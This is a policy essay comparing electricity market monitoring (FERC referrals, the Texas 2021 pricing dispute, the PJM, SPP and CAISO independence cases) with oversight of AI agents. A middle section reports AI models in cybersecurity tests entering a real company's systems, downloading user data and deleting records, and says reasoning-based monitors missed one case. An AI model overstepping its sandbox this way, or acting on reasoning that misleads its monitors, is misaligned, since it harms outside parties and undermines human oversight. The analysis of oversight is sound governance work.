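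There is also good reason to keep a referral secret, since a company that reads it early knows which documents would hurt it and which questions to expect. McGuireWoods, a law firm, describes how a monitor referred the renewable energy company Terra-Gen to FERC after the company had submitted a compliance report. FERC then ordered Terra-Gen to preserve its documents. Terra-Gen amended its report to say it had since learned of the monitor's inquiry, and FERC's staff found that statement misleading. The company paid a $4.95 million penalty and returned $681,007. It admitted violating the tariff and its duty of candor, but neither admitted nor denied manipulation.

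Secrecy also protects the companies. In the year to September 2025, FERC closed at least 12 investigations that had begun with monitors, without publishing the companies' names. A public referral could have damaged their reputations and credit even if they had done nothing wrong. Referrals may also contain rivals' costs and offers, which the referred company has no right to see.

FERC gives companies some protection later in the process. When investigators present their preliminary findings, they also hand over the evidence they gathered from third parties. A company can respond with its own evidence, and investigators sometimes change their findings as a result. FERC's *Enforcement Resources* also lists a December 2009 policy on disclosing exculpatory material (evidence that helps the accused). But these protections do not guarantee that a company will see the referral itself, and the third-party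 evidence may come after a long and expensive investigation.

A reasonable compromise would be to give the company the referral and the preliminary findings, with other companies' confidential data removed. By then investigators should have the documents they need, so the company would have less opportunity to hide anything. Monitors might write more cautiously if they knew the company would eventually read their work. That would be harmful if they left out useful suspicions, but it might also encourage them to check their calculations.

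### The Texas monitor's call to reprice power

The dispute after the February 2021 winter storm in Texas shows how little a monitor can do when regulators reject its advice. Electricity supply collapsed, and ERCOT, the state's market operator, ordered blackouts to keep the whole grid from failing. The Public Utility Commission of Texas, which regulates the market, wanted prices to reflect the shortage, so ERCOT held the price at its cap of $9,000 per megawatt-hour.

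ERCOT ended the ordered blackouts shortly before midnight on February 17, but kept the price at $9,000 until 9 a.m. on February 19. In early March, Potomac Economics, the state's market monitor, told the commission that keeping the price that high for those last 33 hours was a mistake. The commission had ordered the high price because of the blackouts, so the price should have been free to fall when they ended. The monitor estimated the additional cost at $16 billion and recommended that ERCOT recalculate the prices.

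A company that bought 100 MW throughout those hours would have paid $29.7 million, compared with $330,000 at a price of $100. The $16 billion total exaggerates how much money would have changed hands, since many companies had bought power in advance at a fixed price or produced their own. But some buyers had to buy all their power at the market price, and the difference could decide whether they stayed in business.

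The commission refused to reprice the power. Its chairman, Arthur D'Andrea, argued that nobody could know the results of undoing so many transactions. Companies had already paid one another under separate contracts tied to the market price. A retailer that had bought insurance against high prices, for instance, might have had to return the payout if the price were lowered. The state senate then passed a bill to force a correction, but it did not become law. In 2024 the Texas Supreme Court upheld the commission's original pricing orders.

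D'Andrea gave a strong warning about the side effects of a correction, but he did not show that the price had been right. His argument also gets stronger the longer a correction is delayed, because prices are harder to correct once more companies have settled their contracts. The monitor's recommendation would have been much easier to follow during the 33 hours than two weeks later.

Federal regulators have had similar trouble remedying past prices. In May 2015, critics complained to FERC about the results of a Midwest capacity auction that included the power company Dynegy. FERC ruled on the complaints, but a court sent the case back in 2021. In July 2025, ten years after the complaints, Dynegy agreed to pay $38 million, a partial remedy that the Midcontinent ISO would distribute among the buyers who had joined the settlement.

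### Recommendations that operators do not adopt

Monitors make most of their recommendations in regular public reports. In its annual reports on PJM, Monitoring Analytics lists each recommendation with its priority, the year it first appeared and its current status. Some have remained "not adopted" for more than a decade.

A recommendation can fail for good reasons, since the monitor may underestimate the cost of new software or propose a change that makes the grid less reliable. It can also fail because the companies that profit from the existing rule have a say in changing it. FERC requires operators to let customers and other interested parties present their views to the board, and to prevent any one group from dominating. If the parties disagree, the board must hear the minority's position at the same time as the majority's. These rules give a monitor's supporters a hearing but do not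 require the operator to follow the monitor's advice.

The share of recommendations that an operator adopts is a crude measure of a monitor's influence. An operator could adopt 80% of them by accepting eight minor corrections and rejecting two changes worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Recording the estimated value of each recommendation and the operator's reasons for any rejection would be more informative.

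Publishing the advice gives it some force, because state regulators and consumer advocates can use the monitor's analysis in their own arguments. For example, state ratepayer advocates and the monitor both wanted to delay PJM's December 2026 capacity auction. The monitor could not postpone the auction, but it objected before companies had committed to supply capacity at the auction price. Persuading anyone to reopen a price afterwards is much harder, as cases in Texas and the Midwest showed.

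## Where findings about AI agents could be sent

A referral to FERC works because the monitor can name a rule, a company accountable for breaking it, and an agency that can act. A monitor of AI agents would often lack at least one of these.

### Rules an agent could break

The hotel group's agent overpaid the supplier Alder by $4,050 in three months. It broke the group's instruction to choose the cheapest offer, but no regulator enforces that instruction the way FERC enforces a tariff. If Alder had paid the developer to train the agent to favor it, while the developer advertised the agent as impartial, the monitor would have a much stronger case, because consumer protection law bans deceptive claims. The 90 suspicious orders would look the same in both cases, so the monitor would need the developer's files to tell them apart.

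Findings are easiest to refer when an agent does something that is already regulated. If an agent trades shares on an insider tip or sends false information to a grid operator, an agency already enforces a rule against it, though proving intent may still be hard.

Laws written for AI mostly regulate a developer's safety work, not each thing an agent does. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including cyberattacks and loss of human control. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework gives a monitor a specific text to cite, but the developer writes it and can keep it vague. No regulator has to approve the framework, whereas FERC has to approve a power market's tariff.

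### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The office can demand documents and test a model. Under *Article 93* of the Act, the Commission can also ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

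*Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before fining a developer, the Commission must hear its response and show that it acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission can also fine developers for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. This rule resembles FERC's duty of candor, except that FERC's also covers answers to a market monitor.

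Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict a model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex (2026), says the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and can at most impose fines. He is right about cases where the developer refuses.

Article 55, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines. Developers have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the law firm BCLP notes. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

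Outside monitors have no dedicated channel for reporting their findings. The AI Office takes complaints from the public about the AI systems it supervises, and confidential reports from people who work with developers. Companies that build on someone else's model can complain to the European Commission about the model's developer.

The closest thing to a referral is an alert from the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert must identify the developer, give reasons and relevant facts, and have the support of a simple majority of the panel. The Commission can then demand information, test the model or request measures. An AI monitor could send its evidence to the panel, but a vote among 60 people would take much longer than a market monitor's own decision to write to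 FERC.

The monitor might also have to work out which authority is responsible. The AI Office supervises an agent if the same company supplies both the agent and its underlying model. If another company built the agent, national authorities enforce most of the rules for the agent, while the AI Office remains responsible for the model. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this split could delay intervention. The AI Office's capacity is also limited. Before its enforcement powers took effect, only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

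### US state and federal authorities

Under SB 53, developers report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties. The law also requires the office to accept reports from the public, so a monitor could submit them too. But the definition of an incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and harm from catastrophic risks, along with models that deceive their developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that fixed prices or emptied a customer's bank account would normally not qualify.

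New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach with a shorter deadline. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| Authority | What the developer must report | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
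| California | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Federal agencies mostly apply older laws within their own fields. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first offense unless the company broke a specific rule or an earlier order. The FTC and the Justice Department enforce competition law. Securities and derivatives regulators cover trading, and FERC covers bidding software in most wholesale electricity markets. In August 2026, the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* noted a report that the White House might consider an independent regulator for AI models.

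Older laws can carry heavier penalties than new AI laws. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover for joining a cartel, more than three times the percentage in the AI Act. A monitor with evidence that agents had agreed on prices should therefore probably go to the competition authorities first.

All the reporting duties in the table fall on the developer. That makes sense for laboratory accidents, which nobody else may see, but reporting then depends on the developer noticing the incident and deciding that it qualifies. An electricity monitor, by contrast, can refer a company that has reported nothing.

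### A referral for one of Anthropic's incidents

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) rates one involving Claude Opus 4.7 as having the most serious impact of the first three. The table shows how an electricity market monitor's referral could be filled in for that incident.

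| Field | Entry | Can the monitor fill it in? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies involved | Anthropic; Irregular, which built the test environment; the affected company, which Anthropic has not named | Yes, with access to Anthropic's records |
| Dates, and whether the conduct continues | Between April and July 2026; Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on July 23 | Yes, from the logs |
| What happened | In four test runs, the model entered a real company's systems, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Yes |
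| Rule broken | Possibly the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce risks | Not with confidence |
| Effect and cost | The model reached several hundred rows of live data; Anthropic published no cost estimate | Partly |
| How the scheme worked, if the charge is manipulation | The model was trying to complete its exercise | The field does not fit |

The main gap is the lack of a rule that clearly applies. Laws against hacking generally punish intentional unauthorized access, and Anthropic had not meant to test its model on a real company. The model recognized that its target was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. No settled legal rule treats the model's mistake as intent on Anthropic's part.

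The AI Act looks more promising because it also penalizes negligence. Anthropic itself says that checking the internet connections beforehand and watching the logs in real time could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. A monitor could include that in a referral without making any claim about the model's intent.

Anthropic's explanation also changed after the first disclosure. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as intended. By September, it had concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favored continuing. It also said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. A monitor that referred the case in July would have needed to correct its referral in September.

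Self-reporting worked here, but only after OpenAI's disclosure of a similar incident prompted Anthropic to begin its review. The two affected organizations that Anthropic reached first had noticed nothing. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed some that also had internet access. It found the fourth incident, which dated from January, while collecting records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

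Anthropic identified the first three incidents on July 24 and published them on July 30. If the five-day deadline in the EU's code applied, Anthropic's report to the AI Office was due by July 29. Whether the deadline applied depends on whether the AI Act covers tests.

### The EU investigations and the research exemption

In October, the Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI for information about the incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission says publicly that it has only requested information and is assessing the replies.

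The dispute is over an exemption for research, testing and development that takes place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether it covers a test that was supposed to be simulated but reached real systems by mistake.

Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers both companies' tests. The Commission told MLex that a developer's internal use of a model might count as putting it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, reads the exemption as ending once a company deploys a model internally. On that reading, the Act would cover an agent that writes the company's own software, but might not cover a test run before that deployment. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, says the Act cannot create a "regulatory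 black hole" for an experimental agent that leaves a controlled environment.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to clarify the exemption quickly and says the law would need updating if a broad reading were correct. His answer is probably the most useful one for a monitor, because electricity monitors report flawed rules as well as violations. If a safety law may not cover dangerous tests, that flaw is worth reporting too.

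### Who is responsible for an agent's actions

When an AI agent breaks a rule that nobody told it to break, the legal question is usually which person or company should have prevented it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that deployers can no longer claim they could not have foreseen the harm. Only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not exactly how it happens, and published incidents show that agents sometimes exceed their instructions. A responsible company director should therefore not approve an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it.

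Reed and colleagues are less confident that foreseeability will keep working, since no single company knows all the risks. They would keep the regulated company that uses the agent primarily responsible, but give other companies a share of the responsibility based on what they contributed, knew and could have prevented. That seems fairer but would be slower to apply, because a monitor would need evidence about several companies before it could say who was responsible.

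For purchases, Reed and colleagues cite a simpler rule in a model law from the UN's trade law commission. The rule makes the user of an automated contracting system responsible for its transactions unless the other party knew, or should have known, that the system was acting in an unintended way. The café owner would therefore have to pay $1,400 for the chairs if her agent had overlooked a cheaper offer, but she would have a good argument for refusing if the seller had hidden text in its listing to mislead the agent.

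Courts have begun to reject the idea that software is legally responsible for its own actions. In a 2024 Canadian case that Blycha and colleagues cite, Air Canada lost after arguing that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety. The case may clarify what developers owe the public. If the state wins, a monitor could cite missing safeguards without explaining why a particular agent misbehaved.

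Another option is strict liability, which would make a deployer pay for harm even if it had been careful. A monitor would then have to show only what the agent did and whose agent it was. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could deter companies from using agents unless they have practical ways to manage and insure the risk.

### Whether the monitor should stop investigating

An electricity market monitor must stop investigating once it makes a referral. That is tolerable when the suspicious offers are months old and the records are safe, but the same rule would be dangerous for a monitor of AI agents if an agent were still causing harm. Each of Anthropic's test runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so an incident could begin and end before a regulator had read the referral.

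If an update caused the agents of 2,000 shops to place 30 bad orders an hour each, they would place 60,000 an hour, or 2.88 million in the two days that the EU's code allows for reporting the most urgent incidents. Stopping them after ten minutes would limit the total to 10,000.

An electricity monitor may still treat repeated conduct as a new violation, but the distinction between a new violation and the original one would not hold for AI agents. If the same model repeats a mistake at another shop a minute later, the monitor needs to investigate the original case further to learn whether there is one fault or thousands.

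Under a better rule, once the monitor had referred a case, it would stop questioning the developer's staff about who knew what, so that it did not interfere with the regulator's interviews. It would keep working to contain the harm by tracing affected people, looking for other agents with the same fault and making sure nobody deleted the logs. The regulator could order it to stop any of this work, but would have to give a reason.

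Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that conventional monitoring and enforcement will work for agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret. Reed and colleagues also expect that supervision after the event will become ineffective at managing risk. If they are right, even a perfect referral would often arrive too late to prevent harm, so the monitor would need someone who could intervene immediately.

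### Suspending an agent or an account

A power plant can still sell its output after mitigation, so shutting down an agent is more drastic, closer to ordering the plant off the grid. Milder measures such as holding a payment for an hour, lowering the agent's spending cap or requiring its owner to approve the next step are more like mitigation.

Several companies could impose such measures, but each controls only part of what an agent does. A marketplace can close an account only on its own site, a payment company can block only purchases, and a developer can stop only the agents that run on its own computers. Each company also needs an agent identifier, because without one it may suspend the wrong agent or miss copies of the agent it meant to suspend.

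The technology for stopping an agent is improving. Blycha and colleagues describe a system that the chipmaker NVIDIA launched in September. It confines each agent to a restricted environment and can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave. Deciding when to stop an agent is harder. When Anthropic replayed its three main incidents, its new blocking monitors caught the behavior reliably. But other monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterward, missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A decision to suspend an agent should therefore be based on its actions rather than its explanation.

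Automatic suspension would also act on false alarms. With the two tests in the earlier example of 10 million runs, it would stop 855 bad runs a day and wrongly interrupt about 2,000 others. Suspending an agent that manages a clinic's calendar might leave patients without appointments, so its deployer would need a backup, such as a person who could take over bookings.

The legal authority to intervene has to exist beforehand. Power companies accept mitigation when they join the market, and deployers could accept similar terms when they open an account or license a model. Those terms would need to specify what triggers a suspension, how long it can last, how to appeal, and who pays for a mistaken suspension. The AI Act is a poor substitute because the Commission has to evaluate a model and find serious grounds for concern before it can ask for measures against a systemic risk, and withdrawing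 a model would affect every deployer that uses it.

The company that suspends an agent may also benefit from the suspension. A marketplace that sells its own goods might want to remove shopping agents that find cheaper ones elsewhere. FERC's division of labor would help because the monitor would supply the evidence but leave the decision to the marketplace, so it could later report whether the suspension was justified. A regulator could then review any suspension that lasted more than, say, 24 hours.

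## How market monitors are kept independent of market operators

A market monitor has to report the market operator to FERC if the operator seems to break the rules, but in most markets the operator also hires and pays the monitor. Managers who dislike criticism could dismiss the monitor, cut its budget, transfer its best analysts or pressure it to soften a report. FERC's monitoring rule is meant to prevent this. A dispute at PJM in 2007 helped shape the rule, and later trouble at the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) and in California exposed weaknesses in it.

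### The safeguards in FERC's rule

FERC adopted the safeguards in October 2008 in Order 719, *Wholesale Competition in Regions with Organized Electric Markets*. The most important one requires the monitor to report to the operator's board, excluding the board's management members, or to an independent committee of the board. Suppose a monitor finds that the operator's staff ran expensive plants needlessly and cost buyers $5 million. If the monitor reported to the executive in charge of those staff, that executive would see the criticism first and might decide the monitor's next raise.

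FERC let managers keep handling the monitor's administrative matters, such as payroll and pensions. This later caused problems in California, although it had seemed harmless in 2008.

The operator also may not alter the monitor's reports or dictate its conclusions. It may ask to review a draft and comment on it, because knowledgeable employees can catch mistakes, but the monitor may ignore the comments. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, opposed even this review. Its concern is reasonable, because a comment such as "this analysis needs more work" can be honest advice or a warning, and an outsider reading it may be unable to tell which.

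The ethics rules mainly protect the monitor from the companies it watches. They apply to the monitoring firm or unit as well as to its employees:

- They may not have a material affiliation with a market participant or a material financial interest in one. Operators can make exceptions for mutual funds and other investments that the employee does not direct.
- They may not be officers, employees or partners of a participant, or trade in the market themselves.
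- They may not accept anything from a participant worth more than a trivial amount.
- Only the operator may pay them for expert testimony or other commercial services connected with its markets.
- An employee who seeks a job with a participant must tell a supervisor and withdraw from any matter that affects that company's finances.

Without the rule on testimony, a power company could pay a monitor $200,000 to appear in a lawsuit, and the monitor might then be lenient with the company in the hope of more work. FERC's first draft of the rule accidentally banned such payments from the operator too. Potomac Economics pointed out that this ban would prevent monitors from doing much of their job, and FERC corrected it. But the corrected rule still closes off other income connected with the market, which makes the monitor more dependent on the operator.

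The rule on job-seeking is weaker. An analyst who hopes to join a power company in two years could treat it leniently now and apply later. APPA and Ohio's utility regulator wanted limits on what monitors' employees could do after they left. FERC did not require any, though operators may propose standards stricter than its minimum.

FERC also worried that monitors who help run the market become the operator's subordinates, so it restricted monitors' role in mitigation. Many commenters replied that the operator had a worse conflict of interest, because a large power company could threaten to leave if the operator corrected its offers. New York's operator estimated it would need five to eight more employees if FERC took mitigation away from its monitor. FERC found many of these objections persuasive and compromised by leaving monitors a limited role in mitigation.

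Hybrids also get an exception to the reporting rule. Their internal monitor may report to management as long as the external one reports to the board. TAPS, a group of utilities that depend on other companies' transmission lines, warned that some external monitors had only a minor role. An operator could then leave the main work to an internal unit that its managers controlled. FERC therefore required any internal monitor that performs a core function to report to the board.

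### PJM in 2007

In 2007, PJM's monitor was an internal unit led by the economist Joseph Bowring, who answered to both PJM's president and its board. At a FERC conference on April 5, Bowring accused PJM's managers of interfering with his work. He said they believed "the market monitor is first an employee of PJM", with a duty to obey orders. Consumer advocates, utilities and state regulators filed two complaints within the month.

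FERC collected more than 2,700 pages of documents from PJM and Bowring. FERC's *Order on Offer of Settlement and Complaints* (2007) goes through his allegations one by one. The table shows four of them.

| What Bowring alleged | What FERC found |
|---|---|
| A senior executive ordered him to remove a section of the annual report about weak competition in one of PJM's markets | It was unclear whether this was an order. The analysis stayed in the report, but a promise of a later recommendation replaced his conclusion |
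| PJM targeted two of his staff for transfer to the department that ran the markets | The evidence suggested that both had accepted job offers because of their expertise |
| PJM planned to put the head of that department in charge of the monitor's database | PJM had not adopted the plan. Restricting the monitor's access or letting others alter its data might have broken the tariff |
| PJM stopped him from analyzing an auction for New Jersey's utility regulator | The tariff did not give him a right to carry out original studies for states |

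Bowring's full-time staff fell from 15 in 2004 to 13 in 2007, and PJM removed him as chair of the group that worked on cost-based offers. Each change had a plausible explanation, but together they show how managers can weaken a monitor without dismissing anyone.

FERC concluded that PJM had not violated its tariff, which said little about the monitor's independence and made Bowring responsible to the president. But FERC also found that the tension between Bowring and management could prevent him from doing his job. It said that any settlement must have the monitor report only to the board or an independent board committee.

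FERC noted that Bowring had not accused PJM of breaking the tariff when FERC asked him, although he had done so in a January email to a FERC employee. He had then declined to make a formal referral. The state regulators objected that FERC had given his opinion too much weight and had refused to hold a hearing. They had a point, because Bowring still worked for PJM when he answered FERC's questions, which made his caution weak evidence that PJM had done nothing wrong.

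The dispute became public because Bowring spoke at the conference. Giberson, in *Pjm Market Monitor Reports Interference from Management*, suggested Bowring may have felt he had nothing to lose. PJM had announced that week it was leaning toward replacing his unit with an outside monitor. If Giberson was right, a monitor with a more secure future inside PJM might have kept quiet.

The parties reached a settlement in December 2007. FERC's *Order Approving Uncontested Settlement and Denying Rehearing* (2008) describes the result. Bowring formed a separate company, Monitoring Analytics, and PJM hired it under new terms:

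- Nobody may preview, edit or delay the monitor's conclusions. PJM's managers receive the annual report at the same time as FERC and the states.
- The first contract lasted six years, compared with two in PJM's original offer. Later terms were to last three years each if both sides agreed.
- PJM's board may propose to end the contract but must convince FERC that this is justified. FERC must also approve the process for choosing a successor, and the contract continues until PJM has selected one.
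- Five representatives of the state regulators advise on matters concerning the monitor and take part in reviewing its budget.

The settlement set the firm's first budget at $9,276,712, which PJM collects from its customers through a separate charge, so PJM has little to gain financially from a cheaper monitor. PJM's board can still use the budget review to put pressure on the firm, but the state regulators would see it.

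The states still wanted FERC to rule that PJM had violated the tariff. FERC refused because the settlement had already given the states the remedies they wanted. That ended the case efficiently but left other operators without a ruling on what managers were allowed to do. State regulators also thought that FERC's inquiry had fallen short, according to a summary in *Lessons Unlearned*, part of a series on monitors' independence in the trade publication RTO Insider.

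### What Order 719 left to market operators

Seven months after approving PJM's settlement, FERC issued Order 719 and declined to make the settlement's terms a national standard. It reasoned that the parties had negotiated the terms for one operator and that the other operators had not had a chance to comment.

The most disputed omission was a requirement that FERC review any decision to end a monitor's contract. PJM, the New England and Midwest operators, and SPP (for its external monitor) had already agreed to this review. FERC refused to impose it on operators that had not agreed. If an operator dismissed its monitor in violation of the independence rules, FERC would deal with the case when it arose.

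APPA argued that job security would make monitors' assessments more independent. TAPS said FERC had given no valid reason for leaving dismissals to the operators. Under FERC's approach, a dismissed monitor has to prove its case after losing its income and its access to the operator's data, whereas PJM's settlement requires the operator to prove its case while the monitor is still working.

Advance review also protects a monitor that does poor work. It gives little protection if the operator can let a short contract expire.

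FERC turned down other proposals to strengthen oversight. Ohio's regulator wanted monitors eventually to report to a joint board of federal and state officials, but FERC thought this would be slow and might exceed its legal powers. The Federal Trade Commission suggested periodic reviews of monitors' independence, but FERC declined to schedule any and promised to act if its reforms proved inadequate. It also said that no commenter had given an example of a dysfunctional monitor, which is surprising so soon after the dispute at PJM. FERC affirmed the basic decisions in a 2009 order of the same title.

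### The Southwest Power Pool

SPP's case began to test those decisions in the mid-2010s. Two former employees of its internal monitoring unit said SPP had fired them for voicing concerns about interference. RTO Insider's *PA15-6* page, which collects its coverage under that FERC case number, summarizes their account.

FERC's auditors examined the monitoring unit's independence and found that SPP executives had attended the unit's meetings with the board's oversight committee, Utility Dive reports. This gave the executives access to information about the unit's operations that they should not have had. Executives had also helped evaluate the unit's director, approve the unit's budget and adjust its employees' pay.

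The oversight committee was meant to let the monitor speak freely about management. But an employee who wanted to tell the committee that executives were interfering would have had to do so in front of those executives, who might later have decided whether the employee got a raise.

SPP's general counsel welcomed the audit's results. He said the auditors had found no instance of inappropriate influence, had not concluded that the monitor lacked independence, and had not recommended handing its work to an outside firm. His statement is compatible with the auditors' criticism, because they found that executives had ways to influence the monitor but did not show that the executives had used them.

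However, this kind of influence is hard to prove, because an analyst may tone down a report without being asked. The audit also had an important gap. According to RTO Insider, FERC effectively ended the 13-month inquiry without interviewing Joshua Martin of the oversight committee, whose meetings the executives had attended.

FERC called for changes to protect the unit, but the unit stayed inside SPP. SPP says its board's oversight committee has adopted a statement on the monitor's independence and reporting structure. The statement is a weaker remedy than PJM's settlement, which gave PJM's monitor a separate employer and required FERC to rule on any dismissal.

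The case also shows the practical effect of the omission in Order 719. SPP had promised to seek FERC's approval before ending its contract with an external monitor, but the two people who said SPP had fired them worked in an internal unit. RTO Insider's *Order 719* traces the former monitors' concerns partly to FERC's compromises in that order.

SPP had faced a related problem before, when it both enforced reliability standards for the electricity industry and ran a grid that had to meet them. An earlier FERC audit found that the enforcement arm was not independent enough of the rest of SPP.

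### The same weakness in California

FERC (2018) found similar problems at California's operator, CAISO, in an audit covering January 2014 to March 2018. CAISO's executives were too closely involved in the monitoring director's performance review and pay, and in the monitoring unit's hiring, staff bonuses and budget.

Until March 2017, the director of CAISO's internal market monitor reported to CAISO's chief executive on administrative matters, as Order 719 allowed. These included requests to advertise jobs and adjust salaries, which affect how many analysts a monitor has and whether they stay. SPP's executives had also been involved in pay and budgets, so the exception for administrative matters was probably too broad for any internal unit.

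FERC also criticized two less obvious arrangements. CAISO had moved some of its own staff close to the monitoring unit, including people whose work the unit oversaw, which made it harder to keep conversations confidential. The unit had also filed joint comments with CAISO on proposed rule changes, so FERC had difficulty telling what the unit thought when the two disagreed.

FERC recommended that the board's oversight committee review the director's performance and approve the unit's budget, subject only to the board's approval of CAISO's overall budget. It wanted bonuses to depend only on the unit's own goals, not on CAISO's approval. If monitors earned more when CAISO launched a new market on time, for example, they would have a reason not to report a flaw that could delay it. FERC also told CAISO to encourage the unit to submit separate views to FERC whenever CAISO made a filing that affected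 the market, and to use its own lawyers when necessary. CAISO generally agreed with the findings and began making changes before the audit ended.

### Who selects, pays and can dismiss the monitor

The table compares these arrangements with those in Texas and Alberta. The PJM column describes the 2008 settlement, and the Texas and Alberta columns are based on state and provincial law.

| | PJM | California | Texas | Alberta |
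|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Outside firm | Unit inside the operator | Outside firm | Separate public body |
| Who selects it | The settlement chose the first firm; FERC approves the process for choosing a successor | The operator employs its staff | State utility commission | Provincial energy minister appoints its head |
| Who pays | PJM, through a charge on its customers | CAISO, through a charge on grid users | The operator, from its fees | Mainly electricity traders, through the operator's charges |
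| Who renews | PJM's board and the firm | No contract to renew | State utility commission | The minister |
| Who can dismiss it | PJM's board, with FERC's approval | The board and its oversight committee, in the director's case | State utility commission | The province, not the operator |

In all four markets, market users fund the monitor through the operator, but the operator's control over the monitor varies greatly. In Texas, the operator pays the monitor but does not choose it, so the operator would have trouble removing a critical monitor.

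In Texas, the state commission selects the monitor, so the concern becomes whether the monitor is independent of the commission. The monitor, Potomac Economics, publicly opposed the commission's pricing after the 2021 winter storm, which suggests that it felt free to criticize the commission. But when the commission rejected its advice, it had no separate regulator to appeal to, whereas PJM's monitor can take a disagreement to FERC.

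Alberta's monitor depends less on the operator than any of the US monitors do. This helped the monitor in its long dispute with the operator over the public list of offers, because the operator could not end the monitor's work. Political appointment is also risky, though, because a minister who wants low prices before an election, or good relations with power companies, may prefer a monitor who agrees with them.

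Budgets are hard to compare because monitors do different work. The first budget for PJM's outside firm was nearly twice what Addepalli reports for Potomac in New York, but New York's operator also has its own monitoring staff. A small budget for an external monitor may mean that the operator's own staff do much of the monitoring.

### Whether monitors face enough scrutiny themselves

The safeguards are designed mainly to protect monitors from pressure. The economist Robert Michaels argues that monitors also have interests of their own and face little scrutiny. A monitoring firm might, for example, exaggerate problems to justify a larger budget or overlook them to keep a client. More independence would not remove either temptation, and it could make poor work harder to correct.

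One reply is that monitors can do little to benefit from their mistakes. They cannot fine companies, and FERC investigates their referrals before punishing anyone. In the debate over Order 719, New England's operator argued that its monitor had nothing to gain financially from mitigation. Operators may also criticize their monitors publicly. In 2005, a party wanted FERC to disregard PJM's criticism of its monitor's findings. FERC refused and said PJM had "every right to express its views".

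This answers only part of Michaels's objection. A monitor that sets a plant's reference level too low can cost the owner money, even if the monitor gains nothing. Companies can challenge their own plants' reference levels, but outsiders cannot check most of the analysis because it uses confidential data. Monitors also face little competition. Potomac Economics already monitors four of the seven US markets, so an operator unhappy with its monitor has few experienced firms to choose from.

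In its 2018 audit, FERC set out to evaluate both the effectiveness and the independence of California's monitoring, but all three findings about the monitoring unit concerned its independence. The audit therefore also left open how effective the monitoring was. An outside team with access to the monitor's data could test its work. The team might recalculate a sample of 50 reference levels each year, or check whether the monitor missed cases that FERC's own surveillance staff found. This would address Michaels's concern without giving the operator more control.

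### Disputes over what a monitor may examine

An operator that can't edit a monitor's report can still argue that its subject is outside the monitor's remit. The allegation about the New Jersey auction involved such a dispute. Under PJM's settlement, the monitor may now study wholesale market issues if the state regulators' advisory committee asks in writing.

PJM tried again to limit its monitor's authority, and FERC rejected the attempt in 2019. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Denies PJM's Effort to Limit Authority of its Independent Market Monitor* (2019) explains the ambiguity in the tariff, which lets the monitor raise concerns with PJM or FERC but explicitly authorizes it to file a formal complaint in only one situation, involving the possible exercise of market power. If FERC had treated every power the tariff did not mention as forbidden, the monitor could have identified a bad rule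 but not formally challenged it.

Some limits on what a monitor examines are sensible, since customers pay for all of its work. In Order 719, FERC agreed with California's operator that monitors need not formally evaluate each of the thousands of market rules. It also rejected TAPS's proposal that monitors assess whether the benefits of regional markets reach consumers. But the operator should not set these limits, because it could exclude the subjects on which it is most open to criticism.

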